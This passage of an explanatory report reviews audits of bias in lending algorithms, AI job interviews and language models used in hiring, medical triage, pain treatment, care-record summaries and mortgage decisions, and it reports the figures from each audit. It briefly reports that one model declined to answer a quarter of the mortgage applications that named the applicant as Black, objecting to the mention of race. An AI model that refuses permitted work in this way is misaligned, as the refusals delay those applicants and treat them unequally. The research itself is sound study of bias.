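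A lender can charge minority borrowers more even when an algorithm sets the price and nobody meets the borrower. Lenders make more money by raising prices for people who are unlikely to compare offers, and software can learn to identify these people from data such as where they live. The price gaps between minority and other borrowers were largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

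The comparison between lenders has weaknesses. Borrowers chose their own lender, so those who applied online may have differed from those who visited a branch. Borrowers can also pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, so a gap in rates can overstate or understate the gap in total cost. Conventional lenders use software too. A smaller gap online may reflect the lack of a face-to-face meeting, a different algorithm or different customers.

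Better prediction can widen the gap between groups even if no lender is prejudiced. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found this in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), which compared machine learning with older statistical methods for predicting default on US mortgages. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, machine learning can predict more accurately but also increase disparities between racial groups, because the gains are uneven.

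Suppose 100 white and 100 Black borrowers have the same income and credit score, and the old model gives each a 10 percent chance of default. A new model also considers how steady each person's income has been. It lowers the estimate to 6 percent for 60 of the white borrowers and 40 of the Black borrowers, and raises it to 14 percent for everyone else. If these estimates are right, the lender now prices its loans more accurately. But 60 Black borrowers pay more than before, compared with 40 white ones.

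Whether the difference is machine bias depends on whether the lender's need to predict default justifies it. The study does not show how the new model compares with a loan officer, because it compared one kind of software with another. A loan officer might have ignored the unsteady income, or turned down more of the Black borrowers for no good reason.

### Job interviews with an AI

The largest experiment on AI in real hiring concerns interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, mostly for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI that spoke to applicants by phone, or a choice between the two. The AI used a language model to decide what to say, and followed the same guide as the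 human interviewers. The results for applicants who did not get a choice were:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, although the firm's recruiters had expected them to do no better or worse. The AI seems to have gathered more information. It covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, while human interviewers did so in a quarter of theirs. They also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, compared with about 7 percent for the AI. Given the choice, 78 percent of applicants chose the AI, perhaps partly because it could call them straight away.

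The extra hires do not appear to have been worse workers. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in productivity among those hired. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that the new staff performed well with customers, so the AI had not simply helped applicants with weak people skills.

The evidence about bias is much weaker. In a survey after the interviews, about 3 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with about 6 percent of those interviewed by a person. Only 14 percent of the people invited to take the survey completed it, and the figure for human interviewers is based on 22 complaints. The survey also measured how applicants felt, and a woman who felt fairly treated in her interview can still lose the job to a less qualified man.

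Human recruiters made every hiring decision in the experiment. They read or listened to each interview, looked at the applicant's test results, and knew whether the interviewer had been an AI. They scored AI-led interviews higher than human-led ones but relied on those scores less. So the experiment compares two ways of collecting information, and does not show whether software would judge applicants more fairly than people. Jabarian disclosed that he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

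The result may not hold for other jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that an automated interview can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the work. Fluent English matters in a call centre that serves Americans, but an interview that rewards it could put immigrants applying for warehouse jobs at a disadvantage for no good reason.

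### What the answer depends on

Showing that software predicts better than people is of little use if it predicts the wrong thing. The bail algorithm and the hospital risk score both made good predictions, but the bail algorithm predicted what judges were legally supposed to consider, while the hospital score predicted spending instead of illness.

Whether software reduces bias also depends on whom it replaces. Suppose screening software lowers Black applicants' chance of an interview by one percentage point everywhere, less than half the average gap that Kline and colleagues found. An employer whose recruiters had a five-point gap would become much less biased by using it, but one with a half-point gap would become twice as biased. Since most of the companies in the experiment discriminated only mildly, software that is less biased than the average company could make many of them more biased.

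Often a person still makes the final decision, with advice from the software. Jabarian and Henkel cite two studies in which judges frequently departed from an algorithm's recommendations, so the gains in the bail simulation might shrink in practice. In contrast, participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment copied moderately biased advice almost exactly. To find out whether a tool has made hiring fairer, an employer has to compare the decisions its staff made before and after they started using it.

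Finally, a system can do better than people on one measure and worse on another. Suppose fraud investigators open 100 cases and find that 80 of the people are innocent, including 30 immigrants. Software picks 100 cases in which only 70 of the people are innocent, but 50 of those are immigrants. The agency could truthfully call the software more accurate than its investigators, even though it leads to investigations of 20 more innocent immigrants. A paired audit that changed only nationality might find nothing wrong.

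A claim that software is less biased than people therefore applies only to one system in one use, and someone has to test it there, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. A system that passes may still need an audit. If Black applicants lose 21 interviews in every thousand applications when recruiters do the screening and ten when software does it, the employer should prefer the software. It should also find out why they still lose those ten, since it may be able to correct the software.

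## What do audits of language models find in hiring?

Researchers have audited language models for hiring more than for any other kind of decision, mostly with paired audits. Recent models tend to favour women over men, and many favour Black applicants over white ones. On average they also mark down applicants who report a disability. None of these results holds for every model, and audits of the same model sometimes produce conflicting results.

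Almost all of this evidence comes from testing models outside any hiring product. A researcher sends the model a prompt with invented or altered applications, and no real person gains or loses a job. A product that an employer buys may contain the same model, but with different instructions, a pass mark and a recruiter who reads the results.

### Audits of older models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an often-cited audit, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find the résumés most similar to a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons, and Black men fared worst, according to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). An embedding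 model only measures how alike two texts are, so the 85 percent figure is poor evidence about a model that reads an application and answers a question about it.

Other audits of that period had different results. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten language models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés under names or pronouns of different genders. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But when asked what salary to offer, five of the seven offered women less on average, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed. The gap across all industries was under three cents in the dollar. The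 widest gap in any industry was 11 cents, from a model with instructions in its prompt to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion.

### A reversal between model generations

Gao and colleagues adapted the experiment that Kline's team had run on large employers to test 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to invite that person to a phone interview.

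In most pairs, the model gives both applicants the same answer, so the evidence of bias comes from the discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs. The applicant with the white name got the yes in 953 of them and the applicant with the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by all 24,024 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

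If GPT-3.5 had no preference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. The model would favor the white name in about 698 of the 1,396 pairs, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. Gao and colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, which calculates (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs. The result here is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

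None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more had small gaps in the same direction that could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested, and four had no significant gap. The researchers also compared men with women on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten later models favoured women and two had no significant gap. These are seven of the models:

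| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
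| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 answered yes to 91 percent of applicants, so its gap of 2.12 points implies an impact ratio of about 0.98 for Black applicants. Kline's team found almost the same gap in points among human employers, but those employers contacted far fewer applicants, so the ratio was lower. Only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women would fail the rule. The model answered yes to about 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, a ratio of roughly 0.79 for men.

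An applicant's name can change a model's decision even when the model shows no overall racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904. Together, these discordant pairs made up 7 percent of the total, a larger share than GPT-3.5 produced. Some may reflect random variation between runs. In the rest, the applicant's name changed the answer, about as often in one direction as in the other. An impact ratio would not detect this because the effects nearly cancel out, but that balance makes little difference to an applicant rejected because of their name.

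Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, then brought them back as developers improved it. The OpenAI models fit that account, since they favoured white names at first, then Black names, then neither. The wider set of models fits it less well, because GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

The claim about 2023 is weaker still, because it depends on one model, and Gaebler and colleagues found in their audit that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. There is good evidence that recent models seldom favour white names when they answer a simple yes-or-no question, but not that models from 2023 usually did.

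### Before and after post-training

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also suspected, in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), that post-training caused the preference for women and minority applicants. Comparing models from different years can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size and training text. Wang, Shen and Thaler ran a better test in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026). They took ten models whose developers had also released the version from before post-training, and gave both versions the same hiring task.

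The researchers tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and nine without, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates using official data on the education, experience and skills the work requires. They then made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. They stated these traits outright in a short block near the top of each résumé instead of relying on names. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

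The two candidates in a pair had different qualifications, so the researchers could not simply count who won. They estimated how much each trait and each qualification contributed to the choice between candidates A and B:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

The sum covers sex, race, disability, education, experience, grades, skills and the candidates' order. If A and B differ only in that A is a woman and B is a man, only the weight for sex remains. Across the 20 post-trained models, that weight was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, the models chose the woman about 1.13 times as often as the man, or about 53 times in 100.

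The models chose a Black candidate over an otherwise identical white one about 52 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical one without a disability about 48 times in 100. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black helped about as much as an extra eight months. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied more, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

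For the ten before-and-after comparisons, the estimates convert to these chances of winning against an otherwise identical rival:

| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against a man | 50.6 in 100 | 53.2 in 100 |
| Black candidate against a white one | 50.5 in 100 | 52.4 in 100 |
| Disabled candidate against one without a disability | 49.1 in 100 | 47.8 in 100 |

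Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates by 396 and 413 percent, and the disability penalty by 152 percent. These percentages are large partly because the effects started so close to zero. Before post-training, qualifications also had little effect on the models' choices, and a model that chooses almost at random cannot discriminate much. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by between 235 and 352 percent, which is less than the growth in the advantages for women and Black candidates but more than the growth in the disability penalty. The disability penalty was equivalent to 1.6 years of education before post-training and 0.9 years after it.

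Disabled applicants lose more often after post-training than before, and that matters to them whatever the cause. But part of the apparent increase in bias comes from models learning to make firmer choices of any kind. For women and Black candidates, there is stronger evidence that post-training itself adds a preference.

### How the models compare with employers

Wang and colleagues compared their results with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to employers in several countries between 2005 and 2020.

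| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | Chosen 13% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% less often |

The comparison is fair evidence about the direction of bias, but the sizes are hard to compare because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Also, employers in most of the race experiments saw a name, while the models read a line stating the candidate's race. The size of the human bias also depends on which experiment is used. The racial gap that Kline's team found at large American employers was only about as wide as the models' preference in the opposite direction. For disability, another American experiment found 26 percent fewer expressions of interest,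 rather than 41 percent.

Even so, the models' penalty for disability is much smaller than either human figure. An employer who replaced typical recruiters with one of these models might well treat disabled applicants less badly but favour women more than the recruiters did.

### The disability penalty

Wang and colleagues found that the penalty for disabled candidates was larger when they had no work history. Post-trained models were about 7 percent less likely to choose a disabled candidate than an otherwise identical rival when both had worked before, and about 11 percent less likely when neither had. The résumés without work experience also lacked the skills that a job history would have shown. A disabled school-leaver seeking a first job would thus face a bigger disadvantage than a disabled person with ten years' experience. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more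 disabled people.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined 110,295 examples that the research institute AI2 had used in post-training to teach its model Olmo 3 safe behaviour. Olmo 3 was the only model in their sample with fully public training data. Of the examples, 4.6 percent mentioned disability, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. The differences were wider among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race. Another language model sorted the examples, and people who checked samples of its work agreed with it at least 98 percent of the time.

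The researchers also looked inside the model. They gave it the same pair of candidates twice and changed only one label for the first candidate, for example from not disabled to disabled. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and at each layer they measured how far the new label pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. Comparing Olmo 3 before and after post-training, they found almost no difference in the early layers for any group. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect of "Black" by 0.44 and "female" by 0.27 towards selection, but the effect of "disabled" by 0.08 against it. A smaller Olmo model and a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba also showed the least favourable average shift for disability.

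The measurements from the last layer nearly restate the result, because that layer leads directly to the answer. They also show that the groups separate late in the processing. The training data are a plausible cause, but a gap between 4.6 and 5.8 percent is modest, and many other things in post-training could matter. To test this, someone would have to retrain the model with more material about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

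Wang and colleagues suggest that another reason may be that learning to treat everybody alike does not teach a model how to handle adjustments for disability. The usual rule is to ignore race and sex, but disability law also expects employers to make reasonable adjustments, such as a different desk or different hours, and some employers see these as a cost.

### Gaps that an average hides

A comparison of Black with white applicants, or of women with men, can miss a bias against people who belong to a particular combination of groups. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues describe an audit in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned qualifications at random and used names to signal race and sex. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 gave the other groups these scores:

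| Group | Difference from white men (points) |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below white ones, so an audit of race alone would have found almost no difference. Most of the five models gave Black men lower scores than white men, and all of them gave women higher scores than men. GPT-3.5 favoured women here too, although it favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

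A difference of a third of a point in a hundred matters to applicants near the pass mark. About 35 percent of applicants scored 80 or higher. If 80 were the pass mark, GPT-3.5's scores would make a Black man 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than a white man, and a Black woman 1.7 percentage points more likely.

An average over many occupations can also hide bias, as the combined pymetrics figures did. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, that used six models and 98 occupations. The average gap between men and women in screening was near zero, but women did worse in some occupations where most workers are men and better in some where most are women.

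The wording of the job advert can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They wrote two adverts for each of 20 jobs, one that welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds and one that asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The second kind lowered the models' scores for non-white candidates considerably. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also found that adverts full of words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, but those adverts were for different jobs, such as regional director instead of patient care coordinator, so the wording may not be the whole reason.

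The experiment used models small enough to run on a home computer, and its prompts stated each candidate's race or sex directly. It still shows why a model that favours Black names under a neutral prompt could do the opposite for an employer whose adverts stress cultural fit.

### One applicant at a time, or two together

How much bias an audit finds depends partly on whether the model compares applicants or rates them one at a time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again, so a model that ignored names would choose each sex half the time.

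Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and all of them favoured women. If an employer chose interviewees this way, the impact ratio for men would be 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Adding a line stating each candidate's sex raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and gave each label equally often to men and women, the preference disappeared.

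When the models instead scored the same résumés one at a time, from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible. On a ten-point scale, two similar résumés often get the same score even if the model slightly prefers one. When the model must choose between them, that slight preference can decide the result. Bias is therefore likely to be greater when recruiters use a model to rank a final shortlist of nearly equal candidates than when they use it to remove plainly unqualified applicants.

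When comparing two résumés, the models also chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that such effects of test design can be as large as the demographic bias an audit is meant to measure.

### Applications written by AI

Applicants now use language models to write the résumés that other language models read. The experiment on 98 occupations also had models write 35,280 résumés for men and women. Bot Mutiny reported that, after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify it from the remaining text 81 percent of the time. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) described biases that build up from the writing of the résumé to the shortlist and also affect the recommended salary. Hiding names from the screening model would not remove these differences,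 because the résumé's wording is a proxy for gender.

Xu and colleagues measured models' preference for their own writing on 2,245 real résumés that people had written before language models became common. They removed the opening summary from each, had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé, and asked the same model which summary was stronger. After adjusting for differences in quality, they found that GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. They report this as a bias of 82 percent, which is the gap between its chance of choosing its own summary and its chance of choosing the human's.

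Quality is hard to control for, because a model may write better summaries than most people do. The researchers adjusted for measurable features of the text and asked 18 people to judge a sample. The three models they checked against these judgments still tended to choose their own summary even where people thought the human's was better. Models were much less consistent in preferring their own summaries to those of other models. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

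In a simulated shortlist, applicants who had used the screening model to write their summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The effect was largest in jobs such as sales and accounting. It may be smaller with real applications, because the models in the main experiment compared two summaries without seeing the applicants' work history.

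Telling the model not to consider who had written the text cut GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing from 82 to 61 percent and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30 percent. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one reduced it to 30 and 23 percent, respectively. The small models had little preference for their own writing, but if that is because they choose more or less at random, their votes would dilute the large model's good judgments along with its bias.

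### From a model to a product

No audit in this section tested a language model inside a hiring product, with the vendor's own instructions and real applicants. The audit by Gaebler and colleagues comes closest, because it used applications written by real people.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale. The pymetrics software they examined, which did not use a language model, recommended Black applicants less often than white ones. The finding that recent language models favour Black names therefore does not show that a vendor's product is fair to Black applicants, or prove that it discriminated against a rejected white applicant.

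A product might be less biased than the bare model, since a vendor can remove names before the model reads an application. The vendor can also tell the model to be fair, but this is unreliable. When Gaebler and colleagues added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, GPT-3.5's preferences persisted. The preferences also persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the salary experiment, Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

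Other differences might increase it. Gao and colleagues gave each model only the employer, job title, place and date of the advert, and allowed a one-word answer. Real prompts contain much more, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that realistic details about an employer can bring out bias that a simpler prompt does not. Some audits find no overall effect of names, as Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did in *Can AI Judge You?* with four models and 210 résumés.

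An audit result therefore applies only to one version of a model, given one kind of prompt, and to the groups the auditor compared. A vendor can replace the model inside its product without changing anything the employer sees. Suppose a vendor had audited GPT-3.5 with the test that Gao and colleagues used, found the preference for white names, and corrected it by adding a small bonus for applicants with Black names. When the vendor later switched to GPT-4o-mini, which already favoured Black names, the bonus would have increased that bias. The vendor would have to repeat the audit each time it changed the model, using its own prompt and pass mark, and cover disability and age as well as race and sex.

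## What do audits of language models find in medicine, lending and social care?

Audits outside hiring also find bias, but they agree less about which groups it harms. In tests on emergency medicine, models changed their advice when a patient was gay, transgender or homeless. Doctors have long undertreated pain in Black patients, but recent models showed almost no difference by race in tests on pain. One model understated women's needs when it summarised care records. Models available in 2024 recommended worse mortgage terms for Black applicants, but newer ones show either no racial gap or one that favours Black applicants.

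### Emergency patients

In April 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an audit of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They took 1,000 emergency department cases and gave each patient 32 identities, keeping the medical facts the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (a member of a sexual or gender minority). According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

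Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences Omar's team found, though some might look defensible. A doctor treating an infected wound, for example, has reason to ask whether the patient has somewhere clean to sleep. But being gay is no reason to give a man with a kidney stone a psychiatric assessment. Extra care is not always a benefit, since invasive procedures carry risks. Comparing the advice given for patients of different identities shows only that it differs, not which version is right. The imaging result could mean that models recommend needless scans for rich patients or fail to recommend useful ones for everyone else.

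*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 136,000 responses from ten models about simulated clinic patients. The models recommended mental health assessments more often for homeless people, people on low incomes and some transgender patients. The paper is only partly independent confirmation, because three of its five authors also worked on the emergency study.

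Other tests of emergency triage, which decides how urgently a patient needs care, had mixed results for race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes one that compared models' answers with what later happened to patients. Models changed patients' priority in harmful ways in response to homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use, but not race, language or insurance. In an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, changing only the patient's sex altered between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

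Those percentages include some random variation. When other researchers gave a clinical AI system the same prompt twice, it chose a different action 8.7 percent of the time, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. A model that changes 10 percent of its answers when the prompt describes a woman instead of a man may therefore have no sex bias, but chance is much less likely to explain a figure of 44 percent.

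According to Young and Matthews, hospitals are starting to build language models into software for triage, record-keeping and advice to doctors. But Omar's team tested models, not hospital software built on them. An announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, titled *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, described hospital pilots as a next step.

### Pain treatment

Pain is a good test for bias because no scan or blood test measures it, so the doctor has to decide how much to believe the patient. In many settings, American doctors have treated pain less in Black and other minority patients than in white patients. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who believed the myths gave a Black patient's pain a lower rating.

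The researchers who built Q-Pain, a set of invented cases written by a clinician, found that the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 also treated patients differently by race and sex. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models on 50 of those cases and six of their own, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They ran some models under more than one setting, such as with extended reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations.

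The researchers presented each patient as a man and as a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups: white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. The prompt stated the patient's race and sex in half of the tests on the Q-Pain cases and suggested them with a first name and pronouns in the other half. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid (a strong painkiller that can cause addiction) and at what dose. The researchers compared the answers for every other identity with those for a white man who had the same symptoms.

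None of these 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for their total number. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10. Changing the patient's identity altered a model's answer barely more often than repeating the same question did. A less strict correction, applied separately to each group of seven comparisons, left six significant differences. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient opioids more often. The largest gap in offers was about 10 percentage points, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with extended reasoning.

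There is no medical reason to rate the same broken leg as more painful because of the patient's race. One of the six new cases involved sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black people, but leaving it out did not change the conclusions.

The result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, the data could not rule out gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in whether a model offered an opioid. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases, the model offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so the cases were poorly suited to revealing a preference.

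Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white man, the high opioid dose made up 6 percent of one model's answers and 93 percent of another's. A hospital's choice of model could therefore matter much more to a patient's treatment than the patient's race.

In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's pain rating in each case. Two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two usually did. The researchers then removed it, because a model that copies the patient's rating cannot show bias in its own. But if real notes contain the patient's rating, a model that accepts it would avoid one way doctors' bias operates.

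The audit retested the cases on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown bias, and the bias did not reappear. Its results also match those of an earlier study in which GPT-4 and Gemini assessed 40 real hospital cases under different identities. The evidence on sex is less settled. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no significant sex difference in several Qwen models, but they tested other versions and used a different task.

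The models tested included Beam, which had been released only a month earlier. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were smaller and cheaper, and were not those companies' latest. All the models had to answer in a fixed format. A hospital's software might use a stronger model and a longer prompt. The audit also does not show that any hospital lets one of these models choose painkillers.

### Summaries of care records

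Councils in England assess whether older people need help with washing, meals or getting about. Their records can span decades, so a tool that shortens them is attractive. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, reports that organisations in Britain and the United States already use language models to summarise case notes and recordings of visits.

Rickman used real notes on 617 older people in one London borough. A language model rewrote each note with the person's sex swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed. Rickman left out notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma,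 dated from 2024, and the other two, from 2019, served as a baseline.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of Rickman's main measures. Gemma described men's problems more directly. These are some of the words whose frequency differed in its summaries:

| Word | Uses in women's summaries | Uses in men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
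| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent". In another pair, it wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "health complications".

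Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, but the average gap is much smaller. Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health for men than for women. The difference came mainly from leaving out women's problems rather than inventing men's. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the summaries.

Gemma's summaries can affect decisions about care, even though the model doesn't make those decisions. Suppose a care manager has one place left for home help and reads only the two summaries of the 84-year-old's notes. The man seems to need the place and the woman seems to be coping, so the manager gives it to him. The manager would have given it to her if the summaries had been swapped. A paired audit of the manager would find no bias, because the difference arose before the manager saw the case. Human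 review would also miss it unless the reviewer read the full notes.

A later visit to the woman's home might correct the first impression, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to rely on that. The summary may also affect how soon the visit happens. The study did not follow real decisions, so it does not show how often such a summary would change someone's care.

An auditor could also misread the direction of the bias. Rickman used two programs that score how positive a text sounds, and both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. That would help women in a job reference, but councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary can lead to less care.

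The study does not show that any council uses Gemma for this work. The notes were no longer than 500 words, much shorter than a full care record. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a current model. Llama 3's good result may not extend to other material, since another study, which Rickman cites, found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

### Mortgage recommendations

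Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked language models to act as mortgage lenders. They took 1,000 real American loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. Everything else, including income, debts and the value of the house, stayed the same. Each model had to approve or reject the loan and choose an interest rate between 3 and 10 percent.

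GPT-4 Turbo, the main model tested, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount. The model approved about 91 percent of all applications, so the impact ratio for Black applicants was still roughly 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold.

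The gap was wider for applicants with weaker credit. For a typical $334,000 loan and an applicant with a credit score of 654, the researchers estimated an interest rate of 5.88 percent for a Black borrower and 5.41 percent for a white one. Over 30 years, the Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more in interest.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all of them recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for nearly all applications that described the applicant as white, but for only 74 percent of those that described the applicant as Black. When it refused, it often objected to the mention of race. In a real lending system, these refusals could also cause unequal treatment, because Black applicants would more often have to wait for someone to process their application by hand.

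The researchers found little evidence that a higher risk of default justified the higher interest rates. In another 1,000 loans, for which they could see borrowers' real credit scores and later payments, Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo recommended similar interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit when the prompt left out race, but rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers when the prompt included it.

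Bowen and colleagues then told the model to "use no bias in making this decision" and, in a separate test, to comply with fair-lending law. They also repeated the original experiment using applicants' names or cities as proxies for race instead of stating it.

| What GPT-4 Turbo saw | Approval gap against Black applicants (points) | Interest rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
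| Race stated, told to use no bias | None detected | 0.14 |
| Race stated, told to obey lending law | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |
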